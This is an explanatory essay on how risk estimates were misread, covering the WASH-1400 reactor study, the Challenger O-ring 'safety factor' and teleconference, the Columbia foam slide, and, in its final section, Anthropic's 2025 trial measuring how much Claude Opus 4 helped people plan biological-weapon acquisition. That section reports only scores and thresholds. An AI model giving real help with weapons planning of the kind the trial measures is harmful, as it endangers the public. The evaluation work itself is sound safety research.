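Multiplying the two pump failures assumes that they are independent. Suppose that one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables every pump at once, such as a mechanic who fits the wrong part to all of them. If *p* is the chance that a single pump fails, *s* the share of failures with a common cause, and *n* the number of pumps, the chance that all of them fail is roughly

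*sp* + ((1 − *s*)*p*)^*n*

| Pumps | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 10% of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

With two pumps, the shared cause makes a core melt about six times as likely, or 1 in 850,000 per year. If failures were independent, adding a third pump would make the failure of all the pumps a hundred times less likely. With the shared cause, a third pump hardly changes that chance, because the *sp* term stays the same however many pumps there are.

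Rasmussen's team knew about common causes but had little data on them. Its most criticised calculation concerned the control rods that stop the chain reaction in a boiling water reactor. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) explains how the team estimated the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. The chance was 1 in a trillion if the rods failed independently, and 1 in a million if all three failed in 1% of the cases where one did. The team multiplied these two figures and took the square root, which gave 1 in a billion.

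Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The lower figure was absurdly low, and there was no evidence that the true value lay midway between the two figures on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary average would have given about 1 in 2 million, 500 times the team's answer. The reviewers thought it better to give bounds than a single number when the data are this poor.

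Lewis and colleagues also describe a rougher but more solid estimate that NRC staff later made for the whole shutdown system. In 659 reactor-years of experience worldwide, operators had found one such system out of order, during a test in Germany. With monthly tests, a fault would go unnoticed for two weeks on average. The chance that the system is out of order when needed is therefore about 1/659 × 2/52, or 6 in 100,000, which is four to five times the figure in WASH-1400. The staff had only one failure to work from, so their estimate was also very uncertain.

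### What the executive summary conveyed

On its first page, a reader of the summary learned that the risks from reactor accidents were "comparatively small". Two charts then plotted how often various disasters kill a given number of people. The line for 100 reactors ran far below those for fires, explosions and air crashes, and close to the line for meteorites. The reader could find some of the same comparisons in a later table:

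| Event in the United States | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | once in 5 years | once in 25 years |
| Earthquake | once in 20 years | once in 50 years |
| Air crash | once in 2 years | once in 2,000 years |
| Meteorite | once in 100,000 years | once in 1,000,000 years |
| Accident at any of 100 reactors | once in 100,000 years | once in 1,000,000 years |

The table mixes two kinds of evidence. The hurricane and air-crash figures came from counts of past disasters, which had happened often enough to count, while the reactor figures came from fault trees and engineers' judgement. Politicians made a similar mistake during the missile-gap debate, when they compared the known American building plan with a guess at the Soviet one.

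The team described the uncertainty of the reactor figures only in small notes under the charts. The probabilities might be too high or too low by a factor of five, and the numbers of deaths by a factor of four. For the probabilities of the largest disasters on record, the same notes gave a wider range, from a twentieth of the estimate to five times the estimate. A reader who found the notes would have concluded that the team knew the odds of a reactor accident nobody had seen at least as well as the odds of the worst recorded disasters.

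The charts also counted only people who would die soon after an accident. According to a footnote, this made the comparison with other disasters consistent, and a table near the end gave the delayed effects. In an accident with a chance of one in a million per reactor per year, radiation would cause 170 extra cancers a year among 10 million people. At the same odds, the summary's other figures imply fewer than ten early deaths. The summary compared the 170 with the 17,000 cancers normally expected each year and said that the increase would not be discernible. This comparison makes the increase look negligible, at 1%, even though it would add about 5,000 cancers if it continued at that rate for 30 years. The team expected the rate to fall over time.

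The summary's headline figure was a 1 in 5 billion chance per year that a person living near a reactor would die in a reactor accident, compared with 1 in 2 million for lightning. Further on, the summary gave the chance of a core melt somewhere among 100 reactors as 1 in 200 per year, which comes to about 14% over 30 years. If the annual probability could be five times too high or too low, the 30-year chance is between 3% and 53%. A senator deciding how much to spend on emergency planning would have learned more from that range than from the comparison with lightning.

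Both figures can be true because, in the team's calculations, most core melts would kill nobody outside the plant. Either the containment building would hold the radioactivity long enough for much of it to settle, or the molten core would sink into the ground and most of the radioactivity would stay there. But the 1 in 5 billion figure depends on more assumptions than the 1 in 200 figure, including ones about how the containment fails, which way the wind blows and how fast people leave.

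The NRC's press release simplified the summary further. The summary had said that other accidents were about 10,000 times more likely than reactors "to produce large numbers of fatalities", but the press release said that reactors were 10,000 times less likely "to produce fatal accidents". It also quoted the NRC chairman, who called the study "a soundly based and impressive work".

The study also found that small leaks, operators' mistakes and routine disturbances that force a reactor to shut down contributed much of the risk. Regulators could have used this finding more directly, because the AEC had designed its rules around large pipe breaks. The summary explained how leaks and shutdowns could lead to a core melt but did not single out small leaks or human error as leading causes. It said that the team made no judgement about whether the risks were acceptable, but this disclaimer was unlikely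 to outweigh a chart comparing reactors with meteorites, a risk that no government regulates.

### The Lewis review

Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, particularly its executive summary, and in July 1977 the agency set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its seven members included past critics and defenders of the study, as well as people who had not been involved. The group reported in September 1978.

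Lewis and colleagues called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They thought WASH-1400 had made the study of reactor safety more rational and had given the most complete picture of accident probabilities then available. The study had traced much of the core-melt risk in one reactor type to a problem with check valves, which the affected plants had already fixed as a result. The group also accepted the engineers' subjective probabilities, provided they were clearly labelled, and noted that racetrack betting odds are subjective and match the results well.

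The physicist Frank von Hippel disagreed with his colleagues on one point. He doubted that analysts could apply the method to a system as complex as a reactor well enough to show with high confidence that a core melt was much less likely than experience had already established.

The group was certain that the error bands were "greatly understated", but could not say by how much. Nor could it say whether the probability of a core melt was too high or too low, because the study contained errors in both directions:

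- The team probably underestimated common causes, and the reviewers doubted its conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.
- It used cautious regulatory assumptions in many places, and gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident.
- It added 10% of the probability of each category of release to the neighbouring categories, which raised the estimated risk. The group called this "plain wrong" and remarked that it would have caused an outcry if it had lowered the risk.

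A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama shows why the errors are hard to weigh against each other. The fire damaged cables and disabled several safety systems at once, and multiplying the systems' separate failure probabilities understates the chance of such a common-cause failure. But the operators found other ways to cool the reactor, which no fault tree had included.

The team had also studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without widening the uncertainty. One of the two had an automatic pump shutdown that made a certain kind of core melt ten times less likely, but many of the other 98 lacked this feature.

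Wider error bands can also raise the average risk. WASH-1400 used lognormal distributions and reported their medians, the values with equal chances of being too high or too low. Suppose the median is 1 in 20,000, and there is a 5% chance that the true figure is more than five times as high. The mean, which a planner would use to calculate expected losses, is then about 1 in 12,000. If the 5% limit is 25 times the median instead, the mean rises to about 1 in 3,000. Some readers mistook the study's medians for means, and so thought its estimates were lower than they were.

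The group directed some of its harshest comments at the executive summary. It said the summary described the report poorly, did not show the full consequences of accidents, and did not stress the uncertainty of their probabilities. Lewis told the NRC that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, and that it should not have been attached to the report. He said in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television discussion on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen agreed that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty.

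### What the NRC withdrew and kept

The NRC's staff and commissioners then disagreed about what Lewis and colleagues had meant. At a meeting that December, Commissioner John Ahearne said he understood that the error bands were too wide for anyone to use the numbers, even to compare risks (NRC, 1978). A staff member replied that colleagues read the report differently and seemed to find in it the views they already held.

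The commissioners accepted the group's findings in the NRC's policy statement of January 1979:

| Part of WASH-1400 | The NRC's position |
|---|---|
| Executive summary | Withdrew any past endorsement |
| Overall risk of a reactor accident | No longer regarded the figure as reliable |
| Other absolute risk figures | Warned against using them uncritically |
| Peer review | Agreed that it had been inadequate |
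| Individual parts of the analysis | Kept, where the data and techniques were good enough |
| Probabilistic risk assessment, the general method | Supported wider use in regulation |

Few licensing decisions needed to change. NRC staff had searched their files in late 1978 for uses of the study, and found that they had mostly used it to support conclusions they had reached in other ways. Only three uses needed reconsidering. This suggests that the summary had little direct effect on licensing, although the staff could not measure how much the study had influenced their general views. They also found that most NRC letters about the study had not properly qualified its uncertainties.

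The policy statement had a larger effect on the staff. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by Wellock, quotes Tom Murley, who later directed reactor regulation at the agency, as saying that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff". The commissioners had endorsed wider use of the method in the same document, but the staff focused on the rejection.

Two months later, in March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the small leak and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the core melted. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and operator error as major contributors to the risk, and six months before the accident Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and rules did not reflect this. Commissions that investigated the accident called for more risk analysis, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman was calling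 it important to licensing, new designs and inspections.

Better presentation might not have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. Rasmussen's team had studied two other reactors, and regulators could already read the finding about small leaks in the main report. But a summary written for regulators would presumably have put that finding on the first page instead of Ramey's comparisons.

### Whether the number was sound

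The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American power industry's research body, defended the study's 1975 figures, saying they could be too optimistic by a factor of four at most and were most likely too pessimistic by a factor of 12. If so, the figures that critics had discredited overstated the danger. But EPRI conceded that the error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. That is hard to reconcile with another EPRI conclusion, reported in the Nuclear Technology article *WASH-1400* (1981), that the error bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly" so.

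Three Mile Island is some evidence against EPRI's best guess. Suppose that American reactors had run for 500 reactor-years by then. Under the WASH-1400 estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core melt was about 2.5%. Under EPRI's estimate, which was 12 times lower, it was about 0.2%. The accident was about 12 times as likely under the WASH-1400 estimate as under EPRI's, though a single event cannot establish a rate. It would have been even more likely if the true risk was several times higher than the WASH-1400 estimate.

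NUREG-1150, the NRC's later study of severe accidents, gave ranges that overlapped with those of WASH-1400. NRC staff described it as an update and improvement of the earlier work. The overlap makes it less likely that the 1975 figure was far off, but wide ranges overlap easily, and analysts who use similar methods can miss the same things.

The central figure may therefore have been reasonable, but the estimate as a whole was unsound because its uncertainty interval was too narrow, as nearly everyone, including EPRI, came to agree. Lewis and colleagues would have found that fault, and the one in the control rod calculation, even if the summary had been perfect.

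The summary made the damage worse. Udall's objections to it helped prompt the review, and its confident comparisons tied the study's reputation to the overall risk figure, one of the study's least certain results. After the NRC withdrew support for that figure, its staff also became wary of the fault trees, which the reviewers had praised. If the summary had given the chance of a core melt as a wide range and listed the most likely causes, it would have promoted nuclear power less effectively, but critics would have had less to discredit.

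## Safety factors in the Challenger and Columbia decisions

Unlike Rasmussen's team, NASA's managers had a record of the machine in use. By January 1986 the Space Shuttle had flown 24 times. On several flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Because the damage was shallow, managers concluded that the seals had a safety factor of three. On 28 January a seal failed, and the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

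### A safety factor of three

Each booster was a stack of steel segments filled with solid fuel. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, sealed the joints between segments with putty and two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick. At ignition, rising pressure inside the booster was supposed to press the primary ring into the gap between the metal parts and seal it. The secondary ring behind it was the backup.

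Tests in 1977 showed that the pressure bent the metal parts away from each other, widening the gap just as the rings had to fill it. In December 1982 NASA accepted that the secondary ring might lose contact with the metal and formally stopped counting it as a full backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found in 1986 that managers at NASA and Thiokol had continued to rely on it.

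Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. But jets of gas came through holes that formed in the putty and ate into the rubber, which engineers called erosion. Sometimes gas also got past the primary ring before it had sealed and left soot behind it, which they called blow-by.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, explained the factor of three in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report. He wrote that gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius on a flight in January 1985. In an experiment, engineers had to cut a ring to a depth of one radius before it failed. Officials divided the second depth by the first to get three.

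Other depths gave other ratios for the same type of joint:

| Depth of damage at which a test ring still sealed | Erosion used for comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 inch | 0.053 inch, the deepest found on a joint between segments | 2.4 |
| 0.125 inch | 0.090 inch, the deepest that Thiokol thought possible | 1.4 |
| 0.095 inch | 0.090 inch, the deepest that Thiokol thought possible | 1.06 |

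Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, told the commission that the margin was "a factor of two and a half". Alton Keel, the commission's executive director, reminded him that at earlier flight reviews he had relied on comparing 0.095 with 0.090, a margin of about 5%. Mulloy agreed and said that later tests had justified the larger figure. An official who heard only that the margin was wide could not have known whether it was 5% or a factor of two and a half.

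Feynman's main objection applies to all of them. Engineers may build a bridge to carry three times its expected load. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed and the bridge does not have a safety factor of three, even though it is still standing. The O-rings were not designed to erode either, so the expected erosion was zero. Dividing by the erosion that had occurred did not show that the seals could bear more than their designers had planned for.

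Thiokol's engineers had some reason to think the erosion would stay shallow. A jet lasted only until gas filled the space between the putty and the ring, which should have limited how much rubber it could remove. If the engineers had understood that limit well, the difference between it and the depth at which a ring failed would have been a real safety margin, but Feynman thought they did not. They had fitted the erosion formula to data from a similar material, and some data points lay at twice the fitted curve. Doubling the predicted maximum of 0.090 inch gives 0.180 inch, which is deeper than the 0.125-inch cut that a test ring had survived.

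The calculation also assumed that the primary ring sealed. In April 1985 a primary ring in a booster's nozzle joint failed to seal, and gas eroded it to a depth of 0.171 inch. Thiokol's latest model had put the maximum erosion at 0.070 inch. Mulloy explained that with an unsealed ring the gas had more space to fill, so it flowed for longer.

Cold threatened that same assumption, because cold rubber springs back slowly. When Thiokol compressed O-rings between metal plates and then moved the plates apart, the rubber stayed in contact at 100°F. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. Thiokol's engineers thought a booster's secondary ring had only a slight chance of sealing later than a third of a second after ignition. Managers could not use a safety factor for erosion to judge whether a cold ring would seal in time.

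Feynman found a similar loss of safety margin in the rules for the shuttle's main engines. Under the original rule, borrowed from aviation, an engine could fly for a given time if two sample engines had each run for twice that time without failing, which gave a safety factor of two. After turbine blades cracked at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, officials set the blades' limit at 1,375 seconds. They called this conservative because one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, and half of that is 1,900. But two other turbines that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them, and later tests found cracks at 1,150 seconds. NASA could still claim that no engine had failed if it counted only complete blade breaks as failures.

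### The odds of losing a shuttle

Feynman found that people at NASA disagreed by a factor of a thousand about the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and management at 1 in 100,000. At management's odds, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The higher estimates drew on the record of earlier rockets. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Many of these were early flights that exposed design errors, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature rocket. With special care, engineers might reduce the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk.

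NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew. For a crewed vehicle, they wrote, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials also said that crewed programmes relied on engineering judgement instead of numerical probabilities. He asked why, in that case, management's judgement differed so much from the engineers'.

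The estimates for the main engines were just as far apart:

| Source | Chance per flight that the engines cause a failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Feynman made his own rough calculation. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds, with 16 serious failures, only three in the second half. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A flight used each engine for about 500 seconds, so the chance of a surprise was about 1 in 500 per engine per flight, not counting the risk from known problems that engineers had not solved.

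The shuttle's 24 safe flights could hardly have shown whether the chance of a loss was 1 in 100 per flight or 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79% at the higher risk and nearly 100% at the lower. The first loss was much more informative, because the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 22% at the higher risk and 1 in 4,000 at the lower. By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, two of its 135 flights had ended in a loss, or about 1 in 68.

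IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) argues that NASA's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis, the method behind the Reactor Safety Study, contributed to the accident. It quotes Will Willoughby, a former head of reliability at the agency, as saying "statistics don't count for anything".

### How damage became acceptable

Erosion first appeared on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, and no one raised it at the readiness review for the third. The damage became more frequent from February 1984, and officials approved the next flight accepting that some erosion might occur. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, inspectors found damage in several joints and soot beyond two of the primary rings between segments. Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but acceptable".

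Because the nozzle ring had failed to seal that April, Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which required NASA to resolve or explain the problem before flying again. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996; discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). In her account, engineers and managers tested and analysed each unexpected result, judged it acceptable under their own rules, and then used it as the baseline for judging the next one. No single step looked reckless to the people who took it. Vaughan thought the managers had mostly followed the rules, rather than knowingly gambling with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule, so replacing them would not have prevented a similar accident.

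Feynman compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little reason to expect to survive the second. He and Vaughan agree that successful flights made the damage look safe, but he was more critical of the officials, who he thought had fooled themselves.

NASA headquarters received a detailed briefing on the erosion in August 1985, which supports Vaughan. The briefing listed every incident and called the lack of a good secondary seal "most critical", yet it concluded that the shuttle was safe to fly. The commission thought the history alone was enough to require a repair before the next flight.

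But not everyone had come to see the damage as normal. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, warned his vice president in writing that a failure could kill people. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling opened a progress report with the word "HELP!", and he later told others on the seal team that Thiokol should ship no more boosters until it had fixed the problem. He testified that he had not said so "to the right people".

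### The teleconference of 27 January

On the afternoon before the Challenger launch, forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall to about 20°F overnight and reach about 26°F by the planned launch time. The forecast alarmed Thiokol's engineers in Utah. By the company's calculations, the coldest O-rings on any previous flight, in January 1985, had been at 53°F.

That evening, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida took part in a teleconference, which the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed from their testimony. Boisjoly explained that cold would harden the O-rings, so that sealing the gap would be like pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended that NASA not launch unless the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer.

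NASA's managers objected. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he had no data to do so, but that the cold would take the rings "away from goodness". Someone else pointed out that blow-by had also occurred on a flight in October 1985, with the rings at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the soot from the January flight was much blacker and spread further round the joint.

Mulloy said the data did not change NASA's existing reasons for flying. He objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, which might keep the shuttle on the ground until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

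Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, backed his engineers at first. He then asked for five minutes to confer with colleagues in Utah, and they talked for about half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers then agreed that the primary ring could erode three times as much as in the previous worst case and still work, and that the secondary would seal if the primary failed.

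The factor of three had thus become one of the reasons for launching. But the deepest erosion on a joint between segments was 0.053 inch, and three times that is 0.159 inch, again deeper than the cut a test ring had survived. The managers could get a factor of three only by starting from the shallower erosion of January 1985. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended the launch.

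Lund later told the commission that at every earlier review, Thiokol had needed to prove that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the engineers could not. When an estimate is very uncertain, the burden of proof can settle the decision by itself. Suppose NASA will accept at most a 1 in 100 chance that a seal failure destroys the shuttle, and the evidence leaves anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5 plausible. The risk could be above or below the limit, so NASA must wait if the engineers have to prove that the launch is safe, but launches if they have to prove that it is unsafe.

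Even with perfect foresight, engineers could not have proved that all the seals on Challenger's boosters would fail. The two boosters had six joints between segments, and five held. Feynman made this point to Boisjoly at the hearing.

Some participants denied that NASA had pressed Thiokol unusually hard. Hardy called the discussion typical of flight reviews, and Mason said NASA's remarks made little difference to him. The commission still concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

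### Beyond the tested temperatures

The commission later estimated that Challenger's O-rings were at 31°F at launch. O-ring temperatures on earlier flights had ranged from 53°F to 81°F, so Challenger's were 22 degrees colder than the coldest of those. NASA's managers therefore had no flight data close to the conditions they were approving.

Thiokol had fired boosters in colder ground tests, at 40°F, 45°F and 49°F, without damage to the O-rings. But those boosters lay on their sides, and a member of the commission pointed out that workers had smoothed the putty before firing, which they did not do for flight boosters. Two other tests had shown an O-ring sealing at 30°F, but they used a test device instead of a real joint, so they could not show how the ring would behave with putty in front of it.

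Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, understood the boosters' official temperature range to be 40°F to 90°F. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was still about 55°F. McDonald thought this was absurd, because so much fuel would barely cool in several hours at 100 degrees below zero, while the thin rings in the joints would freeze. He could see why NASA disputed the 53°F limit, but not why it would accept a launch below 40°F.

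### The flights without damage

During the teleconference, the managers compared the temperatures of the flights on which they had found damage. The damaged joints had been at 53°F, 57°F, 58°F, 63°F, 70°F and 75°F, with two flights at 70°F. These temperatures showed no obvious pattern. To judge whether cold mattered, though, the managers also needed to know how many cold and warm flights had returned without damage:

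| O-ring temperature | Flights with recovered boosters | Flights with damage in joints between segments |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 |

The commission counted 20 warm flights, but the boosters from one of them sank, so the condition of its rings is unknown. Of the remaining 23 flights, cold and warm, seven had ring damage, including the four coldest. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four would be among the damaged flights was 35 in 8,855, or about 1 in 250. This figure slightly overstates the evidence because the dividing line between cold and warm was chosen by looking at the data.

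A change in leak testing does not by itself explain the pattern. Before each flight, technicians tested the joints for leaks by pumping in air, and from February 1984 they used a higher pressure that could blow holes in the putty. All four cold flights came after the change, so the higher pressure might have caused their damage. But among the 15 flights tested at the higher pressure, all four cold ones had damage, compared with two of the 11 warm ones. The chance of that happening by luck was about 1 in 90.

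Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley analysed the 23 flights in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), an article that the University of Waterloo uses to teach students the danger of judging a trend from part of the data. They used logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the probability of an event. If *t* is the temperature and *p* the probability of damage, the curve is

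*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bt*))

where the data determine *a* and *b*, and a negative *b* means that damage becomes more likely as the temperature falls. They found strong evidence of a temperature effect. They put the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F at 13% or more, and calculated that waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have cut it to about 2%.

The 13% estimate depends on extending the curve to 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight. It also depends on assumptions about how damage leads to disaster, since no joint had failed completely before Challenger. The researchers also knew about the accident when they chose what to study. The estimate is reasonable for a small dataset, but officials did not need an exact figure to see the case for waiting. Even a risk one-tenth as large would have been more than a thousand times management's estimate for the loss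 of a shuttle from any cause.

### Tufte's graph and the engineers' reply

In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, blamed the engineers' charts for the launch. Thiokol had faxed 13 charts to NASA before the teleconference. According to a count that Tufte cited, six had no tables of O-ring temperature or damage, six had one but not the other, and one had both. Tufte graphed an index of damage against temperature and included the undamaged flights. He wrote that if the engineers had shown NASA such a graph, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

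Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) replied that Tufte had misunderstood what the engineers knew and what worried them. They made three objections:

- The engineers did not know the temperatures on all the earlier flights. They had asked for data they needed and had not received them.
- They were mainly worried about gas getting past the primary ring. Tufte's index measured damage more broadly and gave weight to erosion.
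- His graph mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures. On the January 1985 flight the air was at 64°F and the rings at 53°F, so confusing the two could move a point by 11 degrees.

Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but the objections do not depend on his word alone. The first objection is the most damaging to Tufte, because the engineers had only a few hours to prepare and did not have the temperatures to plot. It also shifts the blame to the year after the January 1985 launch, when NASA and Thiokol had time to collect the temperatures. The commission found that neither had analysed the flight history during that year.

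A count of cold and warm flights would have answered the objection about the October flight at 75°F, which NASA's managers used to dismiss temperature as a cause. It might also have given Lund a reason to stand by his recommendation, and Hardy had said he would not launch without Thiokol's agreement.

But Tufte is more certain than the evidence allows. All four cold flights had landed safely, so a manager who already regarded erosion as acceptable, with a safety factor of three, could have seen four successes in the graph. The engineers had also clearly recommended not launching below 53°F, and NASA's managers understood the recommendation but disagreed with it.

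### What reached the launch officials

The officials with authority over the launch were not on the teleconference. Jesse Moore headed space flight at NASA, Arnold Aldrich managed the shuttle programme and James Thomas was the launch director. All three later told the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

Soon after the teleconference, Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, called Aldrich. They discussed rough seas that might delay booster recovery but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy considered the matter resolved at his level. At about 5 a.m. they told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that some people at Thiokol had raised a concern and that everyone now agreed there was no problem. Lucas was outside the chain of officials who approved the launch, and he did not pass the information on.

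The warning had disappeared from the formal reviews a year earlier. After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol and Marshall noted in an 18-page analysis that low temperature made blow-by more likely. For the senior review, someone reduced the analysis to a single chart that listed the risk as acceptable "because of limited exposure and redundancy". The chart omitted temperature, and more than two years earlier NASA had ruled that it could not count on the redundancy.

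Thomas testified that NASA would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of the recommendation. The commission thought a launch "highly unlikely" if the decision-makers had known all the facts. Both judgements came after the accident, when nobody had a reason to say otherwise. They are still more convincing than Tufte's claim about the graph, because Mulloy and Hardy saw the engineers' evidence and rejected it, whereas Moore, Aldrich and Thomas never got to consider it.

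A warning about ice did reach Aldrich on the morning of the launch, but in a weak form. Rocco Petrone ran the shuttle division of Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter. He told his staff in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it was unsafe to launch. One of them, Robert Glaysher, testified that he told the meeting Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich recalled hearing only that Rockwell would not give an unqualified approval, because the ice posed a small extra risk that nobody could quantify. Horace Lamberth, NASA's director of shuttle engineering, said Rockwell's statement did not sound like its usual objections.

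The ice did not cause the accident, but the commission found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous and NASA's decision to launch in those conditions questionable. The phrase "cannot assure" left the listener to decide whether Rockwell had to show that launching was unsafe or NASA had to show that it was safe. Petrone considered the lack of assurance reason enough to stop, while Aldrich was waiting for someone to ask him to stop.

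### The Columbia slide

NASA redesigned the booster joints and resumed flights in 1988. That year, astronauts and the head of NASA's mission-safety office told a risk analyst that they were worried about the tiles protecting the shuttle from the heat of re-entry, according to *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and struck the left wing. While the crew was in orbit, engineers had to judge whether the damage would let in hot gas during re-entry.

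Boeing's engineers used a formula called Crater to predict how deeply debris would penetrate a tile. In tests with small pieces of foam, Crater tended to predict more damage than occurred. The engineers presented this result on a slide headed "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". To an engineer, "conservatism" meant that the formula overestimated damage. A manager reading quickly could easily take the heading to mean that tests had shown the shuttle was safe.

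The engineers noted at the bottom of the slide, in smaller type, that the flight conditions were significantly outside the test database. They estimated the volume of the foam at 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests. The foam that hit Columbia was therefore about 640 times as large and, at the same speed and density, would have had 640 times the energy. A formula that overestimates the damage from small pieces may underestimate the damage from one that size. Challenger's managers had extrapolated 22 degrees beyond data spanning 28 degrees, and the Columbia estimate went much further beyond its data.

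Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the foam had broken a panel on the wing's leading edge. The panel was made of reinforced carbon, not tile, so even a perfect slide would have described damage to a different part of the wing. The engineers had considered the panels separately, using results from tests with ice. In July 2003, investigators fired a piece of foam at a panel, and it made a hole about 16 inches across.

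The board included Tufte's criticism of the slide in its report. He noted that variants of the word "significant" appeared five times with no clear meaning, and that the size of the foam came at the very end. The board agreed that a senior manager could read the slide without realising that it concerned a threat to the crew's lives. NASA officials had often given the board slides instead of technical reports, and the board criticised the agency for relying on them. In a technical report, the engineers would have had to explain why they trusted a formula so far outside the range of its tests, but on a slide they could state their conclusion and the difference in size without connecting the two.

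The slide probably had less influence than its fame suggests. On 24 January, Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, heard in an oral summary of the engineers' work that the foam posed no danger to the flight. Two days earlier, she had stopped a request for military images of the wing. Engineers wanted the images because they could not tell where the foam had hit or how much damage it had done. The board found that the engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe before managers would ask for images, but the engineers needed the images to show this.

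## The uplift ratio in Anthropic's 2025 biological risk trial

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a ratio that was easy to misread, like the "safety factor" NASA's managers calculated by dividing one depth of damage by another. The company had tested how much its new language model, Claude Opus 4, helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. People with the model scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet. This ratio was below the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for concern, but Anthropic still released the model under stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model.

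### The trial and its thresholds

AI developers use "uplift" to mean how much better people perform a task with an AI model than with other tools. Anthropic measures uplift because its safety policy sets capability thresholds, levels of AI ability that require stronger safeguards. A model crosses the threshold at issue here if it can significantly help people who have basic technical training obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic must then apply safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

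Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 describes the trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people from outside the company had up to two days to write a plan. A control group had only the internet, and the other participants also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group |
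|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

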